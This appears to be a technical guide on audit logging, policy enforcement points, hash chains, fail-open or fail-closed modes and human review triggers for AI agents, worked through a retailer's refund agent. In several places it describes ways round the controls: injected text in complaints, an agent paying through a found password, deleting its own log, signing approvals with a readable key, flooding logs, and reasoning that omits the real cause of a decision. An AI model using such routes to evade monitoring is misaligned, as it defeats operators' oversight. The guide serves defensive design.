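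According to Shah and Kathrotia, these spans record times, roles and tool-call identifiers, but not how far the agent should trust a source, what a summary left out or how often the agent used an approval. The retailer can add fields for these to its spans. It should then exempt decision records from sampling, because many monitoring systems keep only a fraction of their spans to save money.

### Refusals, expired approvals and actions that never happened

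Most logs add an entry only when an agent acts, so they omit actions that the retailer's software refuses and actions that it allows but the agent never carries out. B argues that the log should record every authorisation decision, whether or not an action follows. The central point is hard to dispute, although the argument draws on experience with an authorisation service and discussions among developers, not on an experiment.

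A customer will want to know why the retailer refused a refund, and an auditor will want to know whether the agent tried again with a smaller amount. Sharif lists nine reason codes for refusals, such as a missing permission, a repeated request or a revoked agent. None covers a refund that exceeds a limit or one that an employee refuses, so the retailer would have to add its own codes, which the format allows.

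Suppose employee 17 approves the $450 refund at 10:14, but the payment service is offline until after the approval expires at 10:44. If the log doesn't record the expiry, it shows only an approved refund and no payment. A reader can't tell whether the case needs a new approval, whether another run could still use the old one, or whether the payment went through and its record is missing.

An unused approval may be harmless. For example, the courier might find the parcel, and the agent would rightly drop the refund. But the run might instead crash just after the agent has e-mailed the customer to promise $450. If the retailer recorded the approvals, it can find both cases by listing those that have no result.

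B's rule is to write an entry whenever a case enters a state that someone may need to know about, such as "waiting for approval", "approved" or "expired". If the latest entry is "waiting for approval", the case is still waiting. The entry doesn't show whether anyone is working on the case, as B acknowledges, so the retailer needs a separate alert for cases that wait too long.

B also recommends that every deadline follow from a stated rule. An expiry time of 10:44 is hard to evaluate by itself, but "30 minutes, because employees answer most requests within 20" can be checked against actual response times. B mentions other developers' report that a time limit cut off roughly three quarters of long-running work. In an audit, a limit like that would make normal work look like a series of violations.

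A "denied" entry in the log doesn't prove that no refund was made if the agent had another way to pay, such as reaching the payment service directly. B therefore calls for a field that shows whether the service that made the decision also enforces it.

The agent's authority can also change during a run. Kühlewind and Birkholz record each grant, extra approval, restriction, revocation and expiry, so that an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. Shah and Kathrotia add a count of how often the agent has used each approval. Without this count, an agent that retries or restarts after a crash may refund $450 twice on one approval.

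### Eight transfers that change what the agent knows

A decision record can list its inputs correctly and still mislead, because the harness may have altered them earlier in the run. Suppose that during a long case, an employee tells the agent not to restrict a customer's credit until the courier replies. The harness later replaces the conversation with a summary that omits this instruction, and the agent restricts the credit without waiting. The decision record lists the summary as an input but doesn't show that the employee gave the instruction.

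Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, designed their records to expose such changes. They distinguish four places where an agent's information sits: the model's working context, the history of the run, memory that lasts across runs, and the environment of files, web pages and applications. They identify eight transfers, most of them between these places, and put an "audit point" at each, where the harness rather than the model writes a record.

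| Transfer | Example in the refund agent | Main things to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The text of a complaint enters the prompt | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool descriptions and saved memories | Their hashes, and which rules have code that enforces them |
| Compaction | The harness replaces a long conversation with a summary | Which identifiers and user constraints survived, and where the full text is |
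| Memory write | The agent saves a fact about a customer | Source, writer, authority and any check of the fact |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved facts | The original entries, their authority, and any that it replaced or withdrew |
| Action | The agent pays $450 | Tool, arguments, inputs, approval and number of uses |
| Rollback | The harness undoes a failed attempt | What it restored, and which effects had already taken place |
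| Delegation | The agent gives part of the case to another agent | Task, permissions, inputs and returned result |

Compaction, which shortens a conversation, often appears to lose users' constraints. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which compaction methods kept only 17% of user constraints on average. Most constraints survived when a separate step extracted them and pinned them in the prompt. The retailer could extract and pin the constraints in employees' instructions in the same way, and list those in force in every decision record.

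Code can check whether an order number is still in the summary after compaction by searching for it. A constraint is harder to check because the summary may paraphrase it, so Shah and Kathrotia use a model to look for each constraint and a fixed rule to block the summary if any is missing. They don't yet know how much this would cost or how many real omissions it would catch.

If a stored claim loses its source label, an agent can mistake it for an instruction. For instance, a customer might write that a manager promised full refunds on every order. If the agent's memory later contains only "full refunds on every order", the agent cannot tell that this was the customer's claim. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this type of loss in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model they tested. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

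The harness has to attach these labels itself. In the replay test by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Labels can also mark too much as untrusted. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one customer's complaint makes the order data look untrustworthy too. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

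Rollback can leave traces on the server that runs the model, because the server may keep earlier calculations to save time. In 25 of 63 cases that Zhang and Yang (2026) examined, calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored calculations solved the problem every time. Shah and Kathrotia expect this problem mainly where a server keeps a session's state after an attempt is abandoned. A retailer that rents its model often can't inspect the server and should record that limitation.

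All eight transfers use the same record format, with six groups of fields:

- the type of transfer, the run and step, the time, and the hash of the previous record
- the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, and the permissions in force
- the inputs, with identifiers, hashes and labels
- the outputs, with the same details
- the checks and their results, and the constraints in force
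- for actions and rollbacks, the saved states of the environment, the conversation, the memory and the model server

Because every record lists inputs and outputs, an auditor can follow a customer's claim from the complaint through a summary and a saved memory to a refund weeks later. The records averaged 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's own implementation. If each run of the refund agent has 20 transfers, 2,000 runs a day would produce about 21 megabytes of records, not counting the full texts. These records belong in the step log, and the decision record for a credit restriction only has to link to the transfers that influenced the decision.

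### The agent's written reasoning

The reasoning that many agents write out before they act is useful evidence. If the reasoning behind the $450 refund mentions tracking data that the agent never requested, a reviewer has found an error. The reasoning may also show that the agent followed an instruction hidden in a complaint, or that it considered leaving the credit alone. FINOS recommends storing reasoning that the agent writes before a tool call, when it can't yet adapt the explanation to the result.

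But written reasoning can be plausible and still omit the factor that settled the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Much newer models have since replaced both, and a hint in a test differs from a fraud score, so these percentages don't apply directly to a current agent.

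Written reasoning is also weak evidence of what an agent did next, since agents often depart from their plans, as Oota and colleagues found.

Some reasoning never reaches the retailer, such as the encrypted part in Codex. FINOS advises companies to document this limitation. Even complete reasoning couldn't include an employee's instruction that the harness had already dropped from the prompt.

The retailer should therefore label the text as the agent's stated reason and keep it separate from facts that it can check. If a fixed rule determined the outcome, the record can cite the rule. If the model used its judgement, the retailer can test the stated reason by rerunning the case without carrying out the actions. Suppose the agent attributed a credit restriction to the customer's order history. The retailer could run the stored case 20 times with the fraud score of 0.81 and 20 times with a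 score of 0.30. If the agent restricts the credit in 18 of the runs at 0.81 and two of the runs at 0.30, the score affects the decision in this case, even if the agent's reasoning never mentioned it.

This test requires the original inputs and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn. It also shows how the agent tends to handle such cases, which isn't quite the same as what caused the original decision.

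### Privacy and deletion

To protect customers' personal data, Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping identifiers, labels and keyed hashes in the log, and the full text in a separate store with encryption or restricted access.

An ordinary hash is not enough to protect short or predictable data. A fraud score from 0 to 1 with two decimals has only 101 possible values, so anyone who sees its hash can hash every value and find the match. Order numbers and e-mail addresses are also fairly easy to guess in bulk. A keyed hash adds a secret key to the calculation, so guessing doesn't work without the key. Sharif uses ordinary hashes for inputs, outputs and tool parameters, and maintains that nobody can recover the original content from its hash, which is realistic for a long letter but not for a refund amount.

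An outside auditor can't check a keyed hash without the key, and nobody can search hashed amounts for refunds above $400. The retailer should therefore leave the amount, the rule and the approver's staff number readable, and reserve keyed hashes for details that it only needs to match later.

Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering even a hash with an outside service discloses that an interaction took place and when. They suggest using a different identifier for each service where the services don't need to link their records, because a shared identifier can let several companies connect one customer's activities.

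Each entry in a hash chain carries the hash of the one before it, so removing an entry breaks the chain. Sharif replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps its number, time and original hash, and gives the reason for the deletion. The retailer can avoid most of this problem by keeping personal text out of the chain. It can then delete a complaint from the restricted store and leave the log intact. If it uses a separate key for each customer, it can also delete the key so that nobody can test guesses against that customer's hashes.

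Deletion has to extend to the agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia want companies to keep the text behind a saved memory for as long as the memory exists, so that an auditor can trace the memory to its source. If the retailer deletes a complaint, it should also delete the label "probable serial claimant" that the agent derived from it, because otherwise the agent will go on using a judgement that nobody can check.

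The retailer can keep the log and the full texts for different periods, within the legal limits. Once the text is deleted, the log still shows that employee 17 approved $450 under rule 4, but no one can check whether the complaint justified it. The retailer therefore needs to keep the text for as long as a customer is likely to dispute the decision, and to suspend deletion when a dispute begins.

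Keeping almost no records is reasonable for some agents. FINOS allows this for low-stakes work under human oversight, where a leak of the records would be worse than not having an audit trail. An assistant that drafts e-mails for employees to rewrite and send might qualify. The refund agent wouldn't qualify, because it restricts 40 customers' credit a day and some of them will ask why.

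## How can the logging system enforce the definitions?

The retailer's decision map requires an employee's approval for refunds above $400. An instruction in the agent's prompt can't stop a payment if the model makes a mistake, so the retailer needs code outside the model that checks each refund before the money moves and records the result.

### Instructions and enforced rules

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports both kinds of rule. Developers can write instructions in a CLAUDE.md file, which the model reads and interprets. They can also set permission rules, which the harness applies. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets a tool run without manual approval, an ask rule makes the harness request confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the tool.

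Shah and Kathrotia report that 84–96% of developers' security rules in a set of instruction files had no matching control in the harness. The figure comes from *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026), which examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A program picked out lines with words such as "must" and "never", and a language model classed 870 of them as security rules. The model then compared each rule with Claude Code's documented controls and found a match for 16.6%. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 lines. By their strictest standard, which required a control to cover the whole rule, 4.4% of the security rules had a match.

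A deny rule can fully enforce "Do not run rails credentials", because it can block that exact command. No built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none of them reads the content of a commit. A deny rule can block the command that publishes a package, but it can't make an exception when the team is making a release. The retailer's refund rule also has a condition. A control that checks only the refund tool's name can block every refund or none, so the retailer needs one that can read the amount and check for an approval.

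Yan's figures cover only whether a built-in control existed for each security rule, so they don't show that agents ignore 96% of the rules. A team may enforce a rule with its own script instead. The extraction method also missed about a third of the rules, and 58% of the repositories had no GitHub stars, so the result may not hold for large, established projects. Still, the result suggests that companies can't enforce most of their written rules just by changing a setting.

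A clear instruction in the prompt can keep an agent within a limit. In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) tested a lending agent on 50 invented applications, of which 12 exceeded the lender's limit of €5,000 and another 10 contained text meant to manipulate the model. When the prompt included the limit, the model declined all 22, leaving nothing for a check outside the model to block. When only the check contained the limit, the model approved six loans above it. An agent without the check paid all six, while one with the check paid none.

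The test used one model, and Arslan points out that a three-line check in ordinary code would have blocked the same six payments. An enforced rule doesn't depend on the prompt, so it would still apply if the refund agent's harness dropped an instruction when shortening a conversation, or if a developer deleted the instruction by accident.

### One refund through the system

Suppose employee 17 has approved the $450 refund and the agent now tries to pay it:

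1. The model requests the refund tool. The harness passes the request to the enforcement point, the code that can carry out or block the payment.
2. The enforcement point sends the order number, the amount, the approval and a unique operation ID to the policy decision point.
3. The policy decision point evaluates the request. It finds the rule for refunds above $400 and checks that the approval covers this order and amount, is still valid and hasn't already paid for a refund.
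4. It adds its decision to the log and waits for the database to confirm that the entry is on disk.
5. It returns "allow".
6. The enforcement point calls the payment service and adds the result to the decision record.

The service that Shaw tested first evaluates each policy with two separate engines and gives no decision if they disagree about any rule. It then checks whether an operator has switched off the agent or the tool. If anything fails, including writing the log entry, the service returns an error instead of a decision.

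Many systems answer first and write the log in the background. This is faster, but a crash between the two steps can leave a paid refund without a record. Shaw cites a report on a language model gateway whose first background audit queue silently lost data in production. Writing the entry first can leave an "allow" for a refund that the agent never paid, but the retailer can find such entries by looking up their operation IDs in the payment service's records.

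In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) lets only the component that makes the decisions write to the log. Each decision produces exactly one entry, and the entry for a refusal includes the rule the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves these properties for the design but recommends a separate layer of checks around each agent, because real software has bugs.

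The approval check in step 3 is easy to get wrong. An early version of Janus linked a person's approval to an attempt at a step rather than to the proposal, so approval for a payment of 100 could count for one of 1,000,000. Janus had passed all its own checks, and Arslan found the fault only while designing the lending experiment. The retailer should therefore compare the scope in the approval record with the exact order and amount just before payment.

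A check can also receive false information. In one of Arslan's applications, hidden instructions made the model read a request for €40,000 as €4,000, and the check covered only the amount the model declared. The refund agent could make a similar mistake with the price of an order. To prevent this, the policy decision point should get the price from the order system, not from the agent.

### Where to put the check

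The retailer can put the enforcement point in a client library, a tool gateway or a network proxy. Shaw's system supports all three, but the experiments cover only the client library.

| Place | How it works | What it fails to see |
|---|---|---|
| Client library | Code inside the agent's program wraps each tool and asks before running it | Tools that nobody wrapped, and scripts that call a service directly |
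| Tool gateway | A separate program receives every tool call and forwards only those that the rules allow | Actions that don't use its tools, and changes to the agent's context or memory |
| Network proxy | A separate program receives the agent's outgoing network traffic | Local file changes, encrypted content it can't open, and the purpose of a request |

A client library can easily read the plan and the rest of the run, so it can send the policy decision point plenty of context. But it depends on the agent's program to cooperate. In Janus, the client library records a refusal before the action can run, but it can't stop a program that ignores the refusal. Developers can also forget to add the check to a new tool. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) finds that current agent frameworks scatter authorisation checks across the code for individual tools and log inconsistently. Yu proposes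 a standard wrapper that reduces the repeated code, but developers still have to attach it to each tool.

A gateway can enforce more because the tool never receives a call that the gateway blocks. It can also be easy to add. In Arslan's lending application, using Janus through its gateway required changing 34 lines of code, compared with 45 for the client library.

However, a gateway captures little of what happens between tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia introduced faults into 120 test runs, such as a summary that dropped a user's constraint or an approval that the agent used again after a rollback. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while records of all eight transfers of information in the harness revealed 98.3%. The comparison favours their own design because they chose faults that occur at those transfers. But a gateway can still confirm that the agent is allowed to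 restrict a customer's credit without detecting that an employee's instruction to wait has disappeared from the prompt.

A network proxy can catch a script that bypasses both the library and the gateway, as long as the script has no other route to the network. But the traffic it captures needs much more interpretation, because a refund appears as a message to the payment service's address. The proxy may not be able to distinguish a $45 refund from a $450 one without decrypting the message and parsing its format.

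A gateway is the best main enforcement point for the refund agent. It can be the separate service that Thatikonda recommends, which alone holds the credentials for the payment and account services. A network proxy can block every other route to those services without any refund-specific logic. A client library can add the plan and the run number to each request, but the retailer shouldn't rely on it to stop a payment.

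### What a hash chain can detect

The log also needs protection against later changes. A hash chain makes such changes visible, because each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the *i*-th entry, written in a fixed format so that the same entry always produces the same bytes. The symbol ‖ joins the two pieces of data. SHA-256 turns the result into a 256-bit number, and in practice nobody can find a different input that produces the same number. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

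Suppose the retailer's log has 1,000 entries and someone changes the amount in entry 400 from $450 to $45. When an auditor recomputes the hashes, h₄₀₀ no longer matches the stored value. Deleting the entry would break the chain too.

Now suppose a database crash erases entries 998, 999 and 1,000. The auditor recomputes h₁ to h₉₉₇, and all of them match. Each hash depends only on its own entry and earlier ones, so nothing in the first 997 entries shows that later ones existed. If the agent then makes another refund, its entry becomes number 998 and the chain continues normally.

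To detect the loss, someone outside the database has to know how long the log was. The retailer could send the latest hash and entry number to an outside auditor every minute. If the auditor has received number 1,000 and the log ends at 997, three entries are missing. Entries written since the last message would still be unprotected. Shaw's system periodically signs a summary of its log for a similar purpose, but up to several hundred of the newest entries in the exported logs weren't yet covered by one.

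The enforcement point can also help. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a policy decision point that returns a signed receipt with every decision. The receipt records whether the log entry was safely on disk when the service answered. If the retailer keeps the receipts separately from the log, it can use them to look for missing entries.

### Shaw's test of a complete log

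Shaw tested whether a log stays complete when parts of the system fail, and defined completeness as five properties:

- **Answer recorded:** if the client received a decision, the log has exactly one entry for it, with the same outcome.
- **Single record:** no request has more than one decision entry.
- **No phantom record:** every decision entry belongs to a request that a client really sent.
- **Chain intact:** the entry numbers have no gaps or repeats, and every hash is correct.
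- **Fail mode honoured:** if an agent's role requires the system to fail closed, an action runs only after a recorded "allow". If the role only observes and fails open, every action that runs leaves either a decision entry or a marker for the missing decision.

A chain can pass verification after losing its newest entries, so Shaw needed evidence from outside the log. The client gave each request a unique ID and kept its own record of the answer. After each run, a checking program compared the client's records with the log.

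Each of the 70 runs lasted 75 seconds, with 30 requests a second. In 65 of them, Shaw introduced one of 13 faults for part of the run, and the other five had no fault. The faults included crashing or freezing the database, cutting its network connection, filling the storage, and repeatedly killing the policy decision point.

The clients got a decision for 125,112 of their 155,946 requests, an error for 29,166 and no answer for the other 1,668. Every decision the clients received appeared in the log exactly once, and every log entry had a corresponding request. All 70 chains passed verification.

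To show that the checking program could detect a loss, Shaw repeated the database crash in five more runs with a weaker setting, under which the database reports an entry as saved before it reaches the disk. The crash erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified, so an auditor who checked only the chains would have concluded that nothing was missing. The retailer therefore has to check this database setting as well as the order in which its software writes and answers.

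The log also contained decisions that the agent could not have acted on in time: the 4,548 that arrived too late, 287 for requests that never got an answer, and one for a request that the service refused with an error. A retailer whose system fails closed could therefore overstate what it had paid if it added up the amounts in all its "allow" entries.

Shaw tested the fifth property separately, with 17,810 calls through the client library. These runs covered crashes of the database, the policy decision point and the store that holds call counters. No action of a fail-closed role ran without a recorded "allow".

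The guarantee limits speed because each new hash depends on the previous one. The service has to lock a customer organisation's chain while it adds an entry, for about 13 milliseconds in Shaw's test. Across five repetitions, one organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9) if 99% of the answers had to arrive within half a second. Other organisations don't have to wait for this lock because they have their own chains.

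The refund agent makes about 10,000 tool calls a day, or one every nine seconds on average, so the limit wouldn't affect it. A company whose agents make 10 million calls a day would average 116 a second and would have to divide its log into several chains or check fewer calls. Distance from the database also slows the service. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to every exchange with the database, the service returned only about one decision a second.

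All the measurements come from one laptop, which was also in ordinary use. Shaw stopped software processes but didn't cut the power, and tested only one fault at a time. With five runs per fault, a rare error could easily have gone unnoticed. Shaw built both the service and the program that checked it. The result is good evidence that writing before answering works for these faults, but the retailer would need to repeat the test on its own system.

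### How similar tests compare

Shaw names four recent systems as the closest earlier work. Beshane measured speed and didn't inject faults. Beshane's prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it left entries in the operating system's memory, but only about 242 when it waited for each one to reach the disk. Most of the delay therefore came from waiting for the disk, whereas on Shaw's laptop the disk took only about a fifth of the time that each entry locked the chain. The speeds aren't directly comparable with Shaw's 58.5, because Beshane tested a single simple policy without a separate database.

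Over 72 hours, Arslan killed Janus's log-writing program 81,033 times and found no damage to the log. However, Janus lost data when a second copy of the log took over from the first. In one drill, the copy was missing one in 40 acknowledged writes, and the log still passed verification. This is the same type of loss as in Shaw's control, though copying caused it rather than a database setting. A retailer that keeps a backup log should check that an entry has reached the backup before relying on the backup to preserve it.

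The third system, Tracekit, comes closest to Shaw's method. According to Shaw, its developer killed the log service 30 times in each mode, compared what clients had been told with what the log contained, and found nothing missing. Shaw's test adds failures in the other services that the policy decision point depends on.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, checked whether the action took effect, which Shaw's test leaves open. The experiment compared the agent's log with a separate record kept by the system the agent was changing. It included ten types of fault, with 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, simpler designs repeated the action 117 times. The full design never did, because each action had a fixed ID that the receiving system recognised.

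Recognising repeats wasn't enough to establish whether an interrupted action had succeeded. When Xu turned off the step that queries the receiving system after a crash, the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 trials where the action had already taken effect. The refund agent's enforcement point therefore has to check with the payment service after a crash to establish whether the $450 went through.

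### What happens when the check doesn't answer

If the checking service is down, the enforcement point must either refuse the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Failing closed may make a customer wait for a legitimate refund, while failing open may lead the retailer to pay a refund it should have refused.

Failing closed doesn't have to slow the agent down in normal operation. In Xu's experiment, a simple design that refused any action without valid authority blocked all 100 unauthorised actions and was as fast as the design that let them through. The full design, with its permanent records and recovery steps, ran at about one-seventh that speed.

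A system that fails open should leave a gap marker, an entry showing that an action ran without a decision. In Shaw's system, the client library writes the marker to a local file, makes sure it is on disk before the action runs, and sends it to the central log later. Shaw didn't test what happens to the markers when the agent's computer crashes.

Gap markers can also cause double counting. In 65 cases, the client library stopped waiting for a decision, ran the action and wrote a marker, but the policy decision point later recorded a decision for the same action. Both entries were true, but an auditor who added the governed and ungoverned actions together would have counted these actions twice. Shaw suggests adding a link from the marker to the late decision.

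The choice should depend on what a wrong action would cost compared with a delay:

| Action | If the check doesn't answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | Fail closed | The money may be hard to recover, while most customers can wait an hour |
| Restrict pay-later credit | Fail closed | A mistake could harm the customer |
| Export many customers' data | Fail closed | Nobody can recall data that has left the company |
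| Look up one order | Fail open, with a marker | The lookup changes nothing, and an employee can continue with the case |
| Lift a credit restriction that an employee has found to be wrong | Fail open, with a marker | Waiting prolongs the harm, and the retailer can restore the restriction |

The fourth row assumes that the order system has its own access controls. The last row depends on the retailer trusting the employee's finding even when it can't reach the checking service.

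An hour's logging outage would delay about 83 of the refund agent's 2,000 daily runs, a small enough disruption to justify blocking refunds until logging resumes. But for an agent that shuts down overheating machines, refusing to act could cause more damage than acting without a record.

The retailer has to set these modes explicitly. Shaw's system fails open by default, even for roles that enforce rules, so a forgotten setting could let refunds through during an outage. For some roles, the service also continues when its call counters are unavailable and treats the counts as zero. It records the affected rules as "not evaluated" rather than "passed". The retailer needs the same distinction in its own log, or an employee could think the service had checked a customer's earlier refunds.

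Failing closed works only before the action. In some of Xu's trials, the agent had already changed the outside system when it failed to save its evidence. It then refused to mark the action as complete, which left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. The refund agent can't undo a payment by refusing to record it. If the payment service confirms the refund but the log is unavailable, the harness should keep the confirmation locally and send it to the log later.

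### Actions and changes that the log can't show

Shaw assumes that every action goes through the policy decision point. If the refund agent finds an old password for the payment service in a file, it can pay a customer directly and leave no decision entry. The retailer can detect this by comparing the payment service's list of refunds with its decision log every day. A refund with neither an "allow" nor a gap marker means that the refund bypassed the check or that its entry is missing.

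This comparison works because the payment service keeps its own records. It wouldn't reveal an unlogged visit to a website or a copied customer list. Shah and Kathrotia leave unlogged routes as an open problem, along with flooding, in which an attacker makes the agent produce so many events that the log can't keep up. Shaw says the policy engine Open Policy Agent holds its decision logs in memory before sending them on and drops the oldest entries when it runs out of space. A burst of harmless lookups could therefore push out the entry for a refund.

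A dishonest operator who can rewrite the whole database is harder to deal with. They can change entry 400 in the retailer's log and recompute the 601 hashes from there to the end, and the new chain will pass verification. Signing the log doesn't solve this if the operator also has the signing key. Arslan acknowledges that a person with Janus's key could write a false but consistent history.

The usual defence is to give the latest hash to someone the operator doesn't control. *Agent Flight Recorder* can publish hashes on a public blockchain, which makes it very hard to change earlier entries unnoticed. Neither method can reveal an action that nobody recorded.

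The agent may also be able to change the log. If the harness keeps the log in the agent's working folder, the agent can delete it with a single command, and restoring an old copy of the folder can erase recent entries by accident. Shah and Kathrotia therefore require the harness to keep approvals and audit records in a separate store that the agent can't modify. Their design assumes that nobody has tampered with the harness, so it offers no protection if the agent can edit the harness's code or settings.

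A small setup mistake can undermine separation. In one of Arslan's tests, the lending agent could read the private key of the component that checked its payments, so it could have signed approvals in that component's name. Arslan later gave each component access only to its own keys.

The retailer should not give the refund agent permission to edit the log, the policies, the harness or the keys. If another agent maintains that software, any change it proposes to logging or fail modes should have its own entry on the decision map, with an owner who isn't responsible for the agent's speed.

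## When should a person have to review?

The retailer's enforcement point can hold an action until an employee approves it, but the retailer has to specify which actions to hold. A review trigger is a condition that makes the agent wait for a person or sends its action to a person afterwards. Too few triggers let costly mistakes through, while too many keep employees busy with routine refunds and leave them less attention for the cases that need it.

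In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the second problem with a reviewer who is reliable up to a fixed number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 22% when it sent 72% of actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan didn't test it on people, but it shows how extra review could make a system less safe.

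### Eight kinds of trigger

| Trigger | How to compute it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Look up the action's class on the decision map | A script can contain several actions, and a new tool may have no class |
| Irreversibility | Have a person rate each tool in advance | Restoring a database entry may not undo the harm to the customer |
| Amount | Compare the amount with a limit | The agent can split a payment or misread its size |
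| Running total | Add up payments per customer, order or budget | The total is too low if one person uses several accounts |
| Sensitive data on the path | Label data sources, and check what the agent has read before it sends anything out | The refund agent reads customer data in every run, so a broad rule flags them all |
| Low confidence | Ask the model for a probability, or compare several of its answers | Models are often sure of wrong answers |
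| Unusual behaviour | Compare the run with earlier ones | A mistake that the agent always makes looks normal |
| Effect on a person's rights | Mark the classes of decision that the law may cover | The same restriction can be trivial for one customer and serious for another |

Triggers for review work best when they refer to facts. A trigger for "refunds above $400" doesn't depend on who applies it, as one for "risky refunds" clearly would. Turan had three language model personas (one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance) judge how risky 125 actions by coding agents were, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. People might agree more or less than the personas did.

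Most organisations will combine several triggers. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent asks a person when its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so the broadest one largely determines how much people have to review. The guide counts sending e-mails as irreversible, so the refund agent would have to wait for approval 2,000 times a day to tell customers what it had done. The retailer needs a narrower condition, such as an e-mail that promises a different amount from the refund.

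Ordinary code should decide whether a review trigger applies. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against leaving this to a model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent. Hidden text in a complaint could lead such a model to rate a dangerous refund as low-risk. The guidance accepts a model's rating as an extra input if fixed rules check it.

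A trigger can also come too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where people took over some chats from an AI agent. On average, they could make up for the agent's technical limits, but this took extra time. They were much less effective once the customer's mood had deteriorated. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, before the algorithm called them, they resolved problems effectively and partly reversed the deterioration, though they may have chosen chats that were easier to resolve. Still, the retailer has some reason to let employees take over a case before any trigger applies.

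### How far to trust an agent's stated confidence

A confidence trigger is appealing because it targets the agent's mistakes directly. The easiest way to build one is to ask the model how likely it is to be right, but the answers are often far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after their tasks. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted 77%. If the retailer reviewed only cases with a stated confidence below 70%, it could miss most of such an agent's mistakes.

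An agent's estimates of its success tended to separate successes from failures better when made before the task than after it, although the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work produced the best-calibrated estimates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes agents' overconfidence to their tendency to justify actions they have already committed to.

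The same paper finds that confidence scores are useful for ranking cases but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. The retailer can recalibrate by comparing scores with results. If employees find that 12% of refunds with a stated confidence of 95% were wrong, the retailer should read 95% as 88%. It can also review the 5% of cases with the lowest scores without recalibrating, because that requires only a good ranking.

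Recalibration may not carry over from one type of case to another. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that tools such as web search, which fetch noisy evidence, systematically make agents overconfident. A refund agent that starts searching online for courier news could therefore become more confident without being right more often.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) also found large differences between models. They gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and comment moderation, and let each one act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. They inferred a model's confidence from how often it passed cases on, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. An average can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage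 points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on toxic comments.

The models also differed in how accurate a prediction had to be before they acted without a person. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave them a prediction's likely accuracy, some tended to act at only about 55%, while others still tended to refer the decision to a person at 90%. Larger models did not consistently require higher or lower accuracy. If the retailer lets the model decide when to request a review, switching models could greatly change the number of reviews, even with the same prompt.

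Training helps, within limits. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to calculate the expected cost of acting, it chose correctly in nearly every test where it was given the accuracy of its prediction. Without that information, it made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small agents in text-based games for confidence that matched their results. They learned to recognise early which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. A refund agent trained this way might flag complaints about partial deliveries as a type it handles badly, but fail to flag a particular run in which it misreads an order.

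Alternatively, the agent can write its plan five times and send the case to an employee if the plans differ. This takes five model calls instead of one, and a mistake that appears in all five plans won't trigger a review.

### Singapore's four levels and a three-tier scheme

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy agents. Version 1.5, from May 2026, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

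- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** A person approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and can take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** A person approves only critical steps or handles failures. Examples are deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.
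- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, but someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The levels describe a whole agent. With a decision map, the retailer can instead apply them to each kind of step, so that employees observe lookups but approve large refunds.

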